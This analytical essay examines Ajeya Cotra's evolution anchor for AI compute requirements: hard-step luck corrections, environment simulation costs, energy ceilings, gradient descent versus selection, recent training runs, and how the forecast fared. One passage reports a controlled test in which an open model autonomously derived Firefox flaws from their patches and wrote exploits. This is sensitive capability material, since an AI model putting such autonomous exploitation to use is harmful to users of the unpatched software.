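But a builder could also keep one run going. A planet has to finish before its star makes it uninhabitable, while a simulation has no such deadline. The chance of success grows as the n-th power of the time, so the run has to be longer only by the n-th root of the previous factor, which is

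(w/T) × (n!)^(1/n).

With five steps and a w of 100T, repeating whole Earths multiplies the compute needed by 120 × 100^5, or about 10^12. Extending one run multiplies it by 100 × 2.6, or about 260. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the formula is accurate only while success is unlikely, and five waits averaging 100T each take 500T on average. Using 500T, the total is about 5×10^43 FLOP, compared with 10^53 for repeated Earths.

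| Hard steps after neurons (each with a wait of 100T) | Chance that one run succeeds | Cost factor, repeating Earths | Cost factor, extending one run (formula) | Average cost factor, extending one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 | 140 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 6 million | 180 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 260 | 500 |

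The two methods differ because only one keeps partial progress. If evolution on a planet has completed four of the five steps when time runs out, those steps are lost, whereas a longer run keeps them and only has to wait for the fifth. Builders could get the same benefit by saving a copy of the most advanced population and restarting from there.

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* notes that the n! in Carter's formula applies only if the steps have to happen in a fixed order. If they can happen in any order, five steps would multiply the cost by 10^10 for repeated Earths and by about 230, on average, for one long run.

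#### Does more computation mean faster discovery?

The calculation assumes that the chance of discovery grows in proportion to the computation. If the builder runs the same world for longer, this only requires each step to stay equally likely every year, as Carter's model already assumes. If the builder runs a larger world for the same time, ten times as many animals must make each step ten times as likely per year. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), which uses the same power law, leaves this choice open, measuring the time available either in years or in years weighted by the size of the planet or its biosphere.

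Weighting by population size makes sense if a step depends on a rare mutation, because twice as many animals produce twice as many mutations. It makes less sense if a step depends on an opportunity, such as an extinction that clears a niche, because a larger population wouldn't make the opportunity come sooner.

Extending a run also doesn't help if evolution has reached a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom worried that the first nervous system to evolve might prevent a better one from evolving. Only a fresh start would then work, and the expected compute would be multiplied by the reciprocal of the chance that a run starts with the right design. Recognising dead ends early would reduce the compute wasted on each failed run.

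#### Erdil's six orders of magnitude

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil combined Schulman's point with a model by Robin Hanson and concluded that the correction for luck was probably within six orders of magnitude. In Hanson's median scenario, one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that expands visibly. This takes about six hard steps, though anywhere from three to twelve is plausible. If the search only has to be longer by a factor of the n-th root of 10^20, where n is the number of hard steps, that factor is about 2,000 for six steps, 50 for twelve and 5 million for three.

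The number of steps is uncertain. The time the Earth has left suggests about four, but *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) also considers the roughly 0.4 billion years between the Earth becoming habitable and life first appearing, which suggests about twelve.

Erdil's range also assumes that the difficulty was spread evenly over the steps and that every step counts toward the correction. If most of the difficulty was in the origin of life, the correction for someone building AI could be close to nothing. If most of it was in one step after the first neurons, the correction could be far more than a millionfold. We can't use the dates to tell these cases apart.

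### A single hard step

The timing of evolution suggests that few, if any, hard steps came after the first neurons. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* disputes that there were any hard steps. If there were four in total and the last was the arrival of humans, the other three probably all came before neurons. So the most important case is a single hard step after neurons.

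With one step, both corrections reduce to w/T, because there is no partial success to save. A builder who has waited a billion years without success is no closer than one who has just started, so restarting makes no difference. The corrected estimate is 10^41 FLOP for every 600 million years of the average wait. A step that takes 60 billion years on average would raise the estimate to 10^43. One that takes 10^10 billion years, the longest wait that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed, would raise it to about 2×10^51.

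Because all very long waits predict nearly the same dates, a forecaster's limit on w has to come from the prior.

Suppose that human evolution depended on one step of unknown difficulty, that the wait for it began with the first neurons, and that our prior gives equal probability to every tenfold range of waiting times up to 10^10 billion years. After correcting for selection, there is about a 77% chance that the luck correction is more than a hundredfold. If we lower the longest possible wait to 1,000 billion years, the chance falls to about 33%. We can't determine from the fossil record which limit to use.

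#### Does the speed of human evolution rule it out?

On Hanson's model, the average gap between hard steps equals the time the Earth has left, which is hundreds of millions of years. Erdil argued that the transition from apes to humans couldn't have been a hard step, because it took only a few million years. If it had been one, he thought, evolution would have to include around a hundred hard steps. Ahuja and Schmidt accept a version of this argument, writing that we can discard the correction for luck altogether if Hanson's model is right and the relevant abilities appeared in the last 10 million years.

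But the wait for a hard step can begin long before the step occurs, so the short time since our split from chimpanzees does not rule one out. Erdil remained unsure about the argument.

#### What could set a limit

Repeated origins can provide evidence about luck that dates can't. One commenter on Erdil's post relayed an answer heard in person: fairly high intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, birds and humans, so evolution must have "got lucky" several times after neurons appeared. The commenter thought this answer was okay but was not fully convinced. In a set of slides on the same question, Shulman concluded that these cases rule out a hard step much after the Cambrian on the way to that level of intelligence, although the animals' nervous systems share an ancient origin. The cases provide no evidence about the last stage, which only our lineage completed.

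For the last stage, the most useful discovery would be a route from a chimpanzee-like brain to ours in which every small change was beneficial by itself, because that would make very long waits implausible.

#### Counting observers

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which our existence is evidence for theories with more observers, would remove most of the problem. With the same prior and the same single step, the chance that the luck correction is more than a hundredfold drops from 77% to about 1%, and the longest allowed wait hardly affects the result.

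Shulman and Bostrom point out that if advanced civilisations can run simulations that contain conscious people, most observers with experiences like ours might live in simulations. SIA would then favour theories in which civilisations run as many of these simulations as possible. Once intelligence is common enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources for computing, making it more common adds few observers. Intelligence could then be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system without SIA counting against it. So even people who accept SIA may have to make a limited correction for luck.

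### Paying only for the lucky stage

Multiplying 10^41 by the luck correction assumes that each attempt requires simulating all the worms again. But if the lucky step was the last one, only animals with large brains could have taken it. There were never many of those, so repeating that step would take less computation.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* estimates the compute for parts of evolution separately. It models the evolution of *Homo sapiens* as about 100,000 generations of a million individuals, which would take 10^35 to 10^39 FLOP, and the evolution of mammals as a million generations of a billion individuals, which would take 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP. Both estimates imply 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP per lifetime. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second would reach the lower end of that range in about thirty years. Repeating the human stage a thousand times would take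 10^38 to 10^42 FLOP, which is around or below Cotra's ceiling.

A builder who started from a design as capable as a great ape could expect to find even a very rare last step with about 10^41 FLOP. A population of 100,000 animals whose brains each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, Cotra's figure for people, would perform about 3×10^27 FLOP a year, so 10^41 FLOP would cover about 30 trillion years of their brain activity. If the last step took that long on average in one such lineage, only about one planet in 5,000 would complete it within a billion years, even with six suitable lineages.

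The result depends heavily on how much computation a brain performs. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the estimates in Joe Carlsmith's report, which Cotra used, range from 10^12 to 7×10^21 FLOP per second. At 10^21, 10^41 FLOP would cover only about 30 million years of evolution. The builder would also need to start with the great-ape design. Clever animals evolved separately more than once, which suggests that reaching that design takes no extraordinary luck, but only if their common ancestor's nervous system was unexceptional.

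If that ancestor was special, a builder would have to repeat the evolution of brains from the beginning on every attempt, and the full multiplication would apply. Luck near the start of Cotra's count therefore raises the estimate more than luck near the end.

### The cost of a world

The forecaster Nuño Sempere accepted that literally re-running evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, he objected that Cotra's count covers only the neurons. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation also has to compute the animal's surroundings. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, needed a simulated board as well as a neural network.

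Sempere gave two examples of how much computation it could take to simulate a world. The video game Minecraft needs about 5×10^11 FLOP per second. A supercomputer used for weather forecasting can perform 6×10^16 FLOP per second and simulates only the atmosphere. He didn't choose a value between the two, and concluded that the error could be many orders of magnitude.

Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied costs like these by the length of evolution. Running Minecraft throughout would take about 5×10^27 FLOP, and running an older atmospheric model about 4×10^29, both negligible next to 10^41. But a single Minecraft world could not hold 10^21 worms. The cost depends on how much detail each animal needs around it:

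- Cotra's worms perform 10^25 FLOP per second on a planet with a surface of 5×10^14 square metres, or 2×10^10 for each square metre. If every 25 square metres had a computer that could run Minecraft, the environment would cost as much as the neurons, and the estimate would double.
- If every worm needed a computer like that to itself, the total would be about 5×10^48 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Sempere's range but gave up. They couldn't decide how much detail or land to include, or which quiet periods to leave out. Simulating only what our ancestors could perceive would omit microbes that affected their evolution. The deeper problem, they thought, was that a smaller, simplified world would be based on guesses about what evolution might have taken rather than on what it took.

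Like Sempere, Jennifer Lin raised this point, in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. She added that a re-run of evolution would need simulated bodies to connect each brain to its surroundings, and a way to generate brain designs as varied as evolution's. She said the simulation could take up a significant share of the total computation, but gave no figure.

#### Simulating every molecule

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection to an extreme. When a person learns, each computation in the brain directly changes the brain, whereas evolution changes DNA, and a neuron's activity matters only through its effect on survival and reproduction, just like a heartbeat. The post therefore counts all atoms rather than only neurons. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, at one FLOP per atom per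 second for 10^16 seconds. These figures multiply to 10^60 FLOP, though the post gives 10^70.

This is not really an upper bound either, since one FLOP per second is far too little to simulate an atom, as the post acknowledges. The argument is right that nothing about evolution makes neurons special. But someone building an AI only needs to find out which designs work better, not copy what evolution did, and simulating a heart atom by atom is a very inefficient way to learn whether an animal can think.

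Shulman and Bostrom made a similar reply. They thought an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and noted that AI programs often learn in very simple worlds, such as games or theorem proving. Robots in the real world would have a realistic environment without any simulation, but at real-world speed they might need millions of years. Cotra also expected environments to need a manageable amount of computation, because the programs that played video games used about as much computation as the games themselves.

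If they are right, the environment adds little to the estimate. But their case rests on what engineers can do with games and puzzles. Someone who trusts 10^41 because evolution is known to have succeeded with that much computation can't rely on this argument, since evolution never took place in a simple world.

### Ceilings from sunlight

Erdil also estimated the computation in evolution without counting any animals. Computing takes energy, and the Earth receives a known amount of it, about 4×10^24 joules of sunlight a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, this minimum is about 3×10^-23 joules, so the Earth's energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, Erdil then reduced this in four ways:

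| Reason | Reduction (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin | 2 |
| Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2–3 |
| Real systems use far more energy than the minimum | 4–5 |
| Most of the energy does not go into evolution | 2–3 |

He settled on about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Only the first two reductions follow from physics, and they give a ceiling of about 10^52 FLOP. The other seven orders of magnitude, which lower it to 10^45, are judgement. We can check them against the human brain, which uses about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it gets 5×10^13 FLOP from each joule. Plants store roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If all of that energy had powered brains as efficient as ours for a billion years, they would have performed about 2×10^44 FLOP. So 10^45 looks like a reasonable ceiling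 for computation by neurons, unless the brain does far more than 10^15 FLOP per second.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the ceiling by assuming that the average joule of sunlight did no more computation than a joule used by a human brain, or by a whole human body. They reported ceilings of 6×10^40 and 2×10^40 FLOP respectively. Both are just below Cotra's 10^41, which would suggest that her estimate is slightly high.

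These figures don't follow from the stated method. A billion years of sunlight is 4×10^33 joules, which gives 2×10^47 FLOP at the brain's 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. The body uses about five times as much energy as the brain, and dividing by five gives 4×10^46 FLOP. Both results are about three million times higher than the reported ones. The reported figures probably include another reduction, perhaps for the small share of sunlight that reaches nervous systems. If so, they are best guesses about how much energy went into thinking, and they can't replace 10^45 as a ceiling.

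Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget isn't a ceiling on the energy a faithful re-run of evolution would need. The budget also doesn't correct for luck, because it counts the energy of one planet where evolution succeeded.

### Selection that went elsewhere

Much of the selection in evolution was for traits that a builder of AI doesn't need, which lowers the estimate by an unknown amount. Besides the contest with parasites and the repeated lethal mutations, Shulman and Bostrom gave several reasons why natural selection is a poor way to search for intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so a more intelligent animal may leave fewer offspring. In a dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning. A population can also get stuck with a design that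 no small change improves, whereas an engineer would notice and try something else.

Better tests could save some of this computation. On Cotra's figures, a worm that lives for three weeks performs about 2×10^10 FLOP, and about 5×10^30 such worms have lived since the first neurons. If a test lasting one simulated hour could rank their nervous systems as well as a whole life does, the total computation would fall about 500-fold. A builder would probably also need fewer tests if they were less noisy than survival in the wild.

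According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the evolution anchor deserves a weight of 3% rather than 10% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Lowering the weight brings forecasts forward but leaves the ceiling at 10^41. Lowering the ceiling would require an estimate of how much of evolution's search AI developers can avoid, and nobody has a good one.

Reducing the computation per test can offset bad odds only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the number of tries needed. If the last step needed 40 bits to be right at once, and getting only some of them right didn't help, a developer who varied designs at random would still need about 10^12 tries. A series of gradually harder tasks could reduce that number by rewarding partial progress that natural selection did not favor. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, could also reduce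 it, because it calculates which small changes would help instead of trying them at random. Both need partial progress that a test can detect, and we don't know whether the last step offered any.

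## Testing the estimate against the machines built since

Since Cotra made her estimate in 2020, developers have trained AI systems far larger than any that existed then. Unlike fossils and genomes, these systems show how much computation engineers needed to produce abilities that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, a language model released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is 200 trillion times as large.

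| Computation | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5×10^24 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | 15.7 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | 14.3 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 | more than 15 |
| The largest known AI data centre, running for a year | about 2×10^28 | 12.7 |

Epoch AI rates the data centre in the last row as equal to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If it ran at full speed, with each chip performing about 10^15 FLOP per second, it would need about 4.5 trillion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

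Most developers keep their training computation secret, so many published figures are estimates. When Epoch AI can't count chips or data, it infers the computation from a model's test scores. When it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which hardly matters against a gap of fourteen orders of magnitude.

The row for Claude comes from its developer, Anthropic. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The disclosure covers most of the models but not all, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026)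 that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, took 1.5×10^26 floating-point operations. If that is about right, Anthropic's models became much more capable in a year without needing much more training computation.

These figures cover only the final training run, whereas Cotra's count for evolution covers every animal that ever lived, including all the failed designs. A fair comparison would add the experiments that developers run to find a good design. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the large companies spend heavily on these experiments before committing to a long run. Nobody has published a total, but even if the experiments used a thousand times as much computation as the largest final run, the gap with Cotra's count would still be eleven orders of magnitude.

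Algorithms have also improved, and Cotra's anchors describe what a developer would need with the algorithms of 2020. Scott Alexander's 2026 review of her forecast on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites Epoch's finding that better algorithms have made each FLOP about three times as effective every year, or about 730 times over six years. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would therefore be equivalent to about 7×10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is more than Cotra's lifetime anchor (10^28), about 140 times less than her lowest neural-network anchor (10^31), and twelve orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

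#### What the systems can do

Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. On Anthropic's own version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 127, Fable 5.2 scores 179, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scores 186.

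Bogaart and colleagues, for example, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox web browser by itself, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already written fixes for the flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users. The model worked out each flaw from its fix and wrote a program to exploit it, and humans are the only animals that can do anything similar.

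AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so we cannot learn from these systems how much computation transformative AI needs. But they show that a machine can acquire many abilities that only people had before, with a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's estimate. This is mainly because engineers search better than natural selection does and start from something that natural selection did not have.

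### Why a gradient is cheaper than selection

An animal either lives or dies, so its survival carries very little information about which of its genes were good.

Developers use gradient descent, which gets far more out of each attempt. A neural network has n adjustable settings (often billions), and a number called the loss measures how badly it is doing. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate how much the loss would change if each setting moved slightly. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Gradient descent then moves all n settings a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process.

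A searcher without backpropagation can nudge all n settings at random and see whether the loss falls. Each trial produces a single number, and a random direction captures on average only 1/n of the squared slope in the steepest direction. Estimating the whole slope therefore takes on the order of n trials. With a billion settings, that is roughly a billion trials, while backpropagation takes only as much computation as a few runs of the model.

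In practice the penalty is often much smaller, because only some directions matter. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in 2017, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. Their evolution strategy made many copies of a network, changed each copy at random, scored them all, and moved the original towards the copies that did best. They compared it with methods based on gradients on two kinds of task:

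- **Learning from rewards.** On 51 Atari video games, the evolution strategy beat a standard gradient method on 23 and lost on 28, with about the same total computation. It needed several times as much playing experience, but it saved computation by skipping backpropagation.
- **Learning from correct answers.** On recognising handwritten digits, where the right answer is known for every image, OpenAI reported that the evolution strategy could be as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

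The difference between the two tasks matters for Cotra's estimate. In the games, a network's only feedback was its score, and nobody could calculate exactly how each setting affected that score. Gradient-based methods also had to estimate these effects by trial and error, so they lost most of their advantage. The evolution of intelligence was a problem like the games, since animals got a noisy score and no correct answers. If engineers had to solve it in the same form, they could not count on using a billion times less computation than evolution, or even a thousand times less.

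In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used evolution to tune all the settings of language models, up to several billion per model, with a population of only 30 altered copies at a time. On an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, this did better than two widely used reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards using gradients. The method did not need a billion trials per step, probably because the models had already learned language and arithmetic through gradient descent on an enormous amount of text, so many small changes would help. The result shows that evolution can improve a capable system efficiently, but it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to find one starting from random settings.

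Cotra's genome anchor, like her evolution anchor, is based on a search for a brain-like learning system, but as Epoch AI explains, it assumes that gradients make the search much more efficient than evolution. Its median is 3×10^33 FLOP, about 7.5 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra derived the two figures differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much compute gradients save, but it shows how large she thought the saving could be.

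### Learning from what people wrote

Gradient descent works best when there are correct answers to compare with, and human writing supplies trillions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a passage and predicts the next word or part of a word. The text contains the right answer, so every prediction produces a loss and a direction in which to improve. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and behave as a useful assistant.

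In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared pretraining to natural selection, calling pretraining "our crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has equipped it to, while a network with random settings needs pretraining to give it a start. Pretraining does play a similar role to evolution, but it copies language, mathematics and science that people had already produced, whereas evolution had to find brains that could invent them.

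Because the largest training runs show how much compute it takes to learn from people who already have human-level intelligence, they are not evidence that anyone could find it from scratch with less than 10^41 FLOP.

We can put a rough upper limit on the computation that went into producing the text. Epoch AI uses a round figure of 100 billion people who have ever lived. If each had lived for thirty years with a brain that performed 10^15 FLOP per second, all human thinking to date would come to about 10^35 FLOP. Adding that to the computation used to train a language model would still leave the total a million times below Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. So culture by itself can't account for the gap. But this calculation leaves out the search that produced human brains, which Cotra's estimate was meant to measure.

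DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned without human examples. Starting from only the rules, it became better than any person at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. This search from scratch needed very little computation by evolution's standards. But a board game has a small, perfectly known world, a clear winner and, in self-play, an opponent that is always exactly as strong as the learner. Nobody has built an environment in which general intelligence emerges in the same way.

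#### Is there a smooth path?

Language models also provide some evidence on whether the last stage of the search, from a great ape's mind to a human's, allows partial progress that a test can detect.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's losses for every generation since 2023. According to 机器之心, they fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for the strongest unreleased model. The loss stayed at 0.279 for three generations in 2024 and early 2025, but the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5 over those generations. Kaplan attributes the rise to reinforcement learning.

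So there is a path to many human abilities on which small improvements are detectable almost all the way. This helps engineers, and it is a reason to doubt that these abilities require a large, indivisible leap. It is weaker evidence about evolution. A model can be rewarded for predicting the next step of a proof because somebody wrote the proof down, but an ape that was slightly closer to being able to write one gained nothing from it. The smooth path may exist only because people already have these abilities and left written examples for models to learn from.

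This doesn't matter for most forecasts, because developers have the text. It matters to anyone who uses 10^41 as a fallback, believing that a brute-force repeat of evolution would still succeed if learning from human data stopped working. That belief is untested, and the full correction for luck applies to it.

### The forecast's record

Cotra's model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She took 2050 as her median, then moved it to 2040 by 2022. Most forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner than that.

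#### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, arguing that an engineered mind would use computation so differently from a brain or natural selection that the amount they used tells us almost nothing about the amount it would need. He recalled dismissing an estimate based on evolution as absurdly large when someone showed it to him in about 2006. He thought it appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind, because brute-force search doesn't require that knowledge. He also pointed out that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI about thirty years ahead, whatever the year, and that a 2020 report with a median of 2050 fitted the pattern exactly.

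Karnofsky replied that most of this missed the point, since Cotra's estimates were meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable by a certain year, someone will probably have developed it by then, through that route or a cheaper one. As for the thirty-year pattern, Karnofsky thought that Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level machines between 2010 and 2020 looked impressive for its time, and that being grouped with it did not discredit Cotra's estimates.

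Yudkowsky objected that the bounding argument assumes the compute-heavy route works at all. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has run that exact experiment, because developers kept changing their methods. But pretraining losses were still falling in November 2026, and the models are far beyond GPT-4, so his doubts about the general approach have not held up. His expectation that a route needing less compute would arrive well before 2050 has held up much better. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky's reasoning allowed for deep learning to succeed quickly or for researchers to find something better in the meantime, and the first happened.

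This exchange was mostly about the neural-network anchors. For the evolution anchor, whether the route works at all depends on how lucky evolution was.

#### Lin, Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn

In a 2022 review, Jennifer Lin raised the problem of how much computation it would take to simulate bodies and surroundings, and also argued that computation alone would not be enough. To repeat evolution's search, a developer has to specify a space of possible designs that contains one capable of general intelligence and that can be searched efficiently. Evolution had such a space, built from DNA and the chemistry of growing embryos, but we do not know how to write down an equivalent for computer programs. If the space leaves out the right designs, the search will fail whether it uses 10^41 FLOP or 10^51.

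I think the success of language models weakens this objection without removing it.

Gradient descent has turned out to search the space of large neural networks well when it has human text to learn from. This doesn't show whether a search of the same space would work without the text.

The blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended almost entirely on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation for anything, even simulating 500 million years of animal life. He added that she based her forecast for algorithms on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of ranges. He also guessed, correctly, that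 algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

#### Alexander's verdict

Alexander agrees that the forecast went wrong on algorithms. Cotra had assumed that the computation needed for a given task would halve every two to three years, an efficiency gain of roughly 30% a year. The actual gain was about 200% a year. Her main evidence was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative system because she expected progress on it to be harder. Later research found that progress is much slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard tasks like those at the frontier of AI.

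Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by how well algorithms use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's figures imply 10.7-fold. At those rates, the error compounds to a factor of about 700 in six years. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's median of 10^41. The slip doesn't affect his argument, because he found that the anchors hardly influenced the result. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the middle one, a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days, gives almost the same dates as the full set. The evolution anchor therefore explains neither the forecast's error nor what Cotra got right, including the enormous growth in spending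 on computation.

His account of what drove progress may already need revising. He wrote that improvement since 2020 had come from computation, although by the figures he cites algorithms contributed nearly as much. Kaplan now says that algorithms have become the main source of progress, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心. Computation would still matter for experiments and for producing training data. If Kaplan is right, the gap in orders of magnitude between the largest training run and an anchor is a poor measure of the distance to transformative AI, because abilities could keep growing while the gap stays the same.

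### Forecasts without evolution

Current forecasts rely mostly on direct measurements of AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence for this forecast is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That estimate does not depend on assumptions about evolution, such as how many nematodes have lived or whether the step from apes to people was lucky.

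Cotra's work still influenced the project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads it, has recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to the value he thought most accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. He says that working with the model changed his mind. A critic on LessWrong replied that the project's later models obviously do not build on hers. They do share her method of estimating how much effective computation a task needs and when developers will have it. But they no longer need evolution to estimate the computation required, because forecasters can measure how quickly real systems are improving at the tasks.
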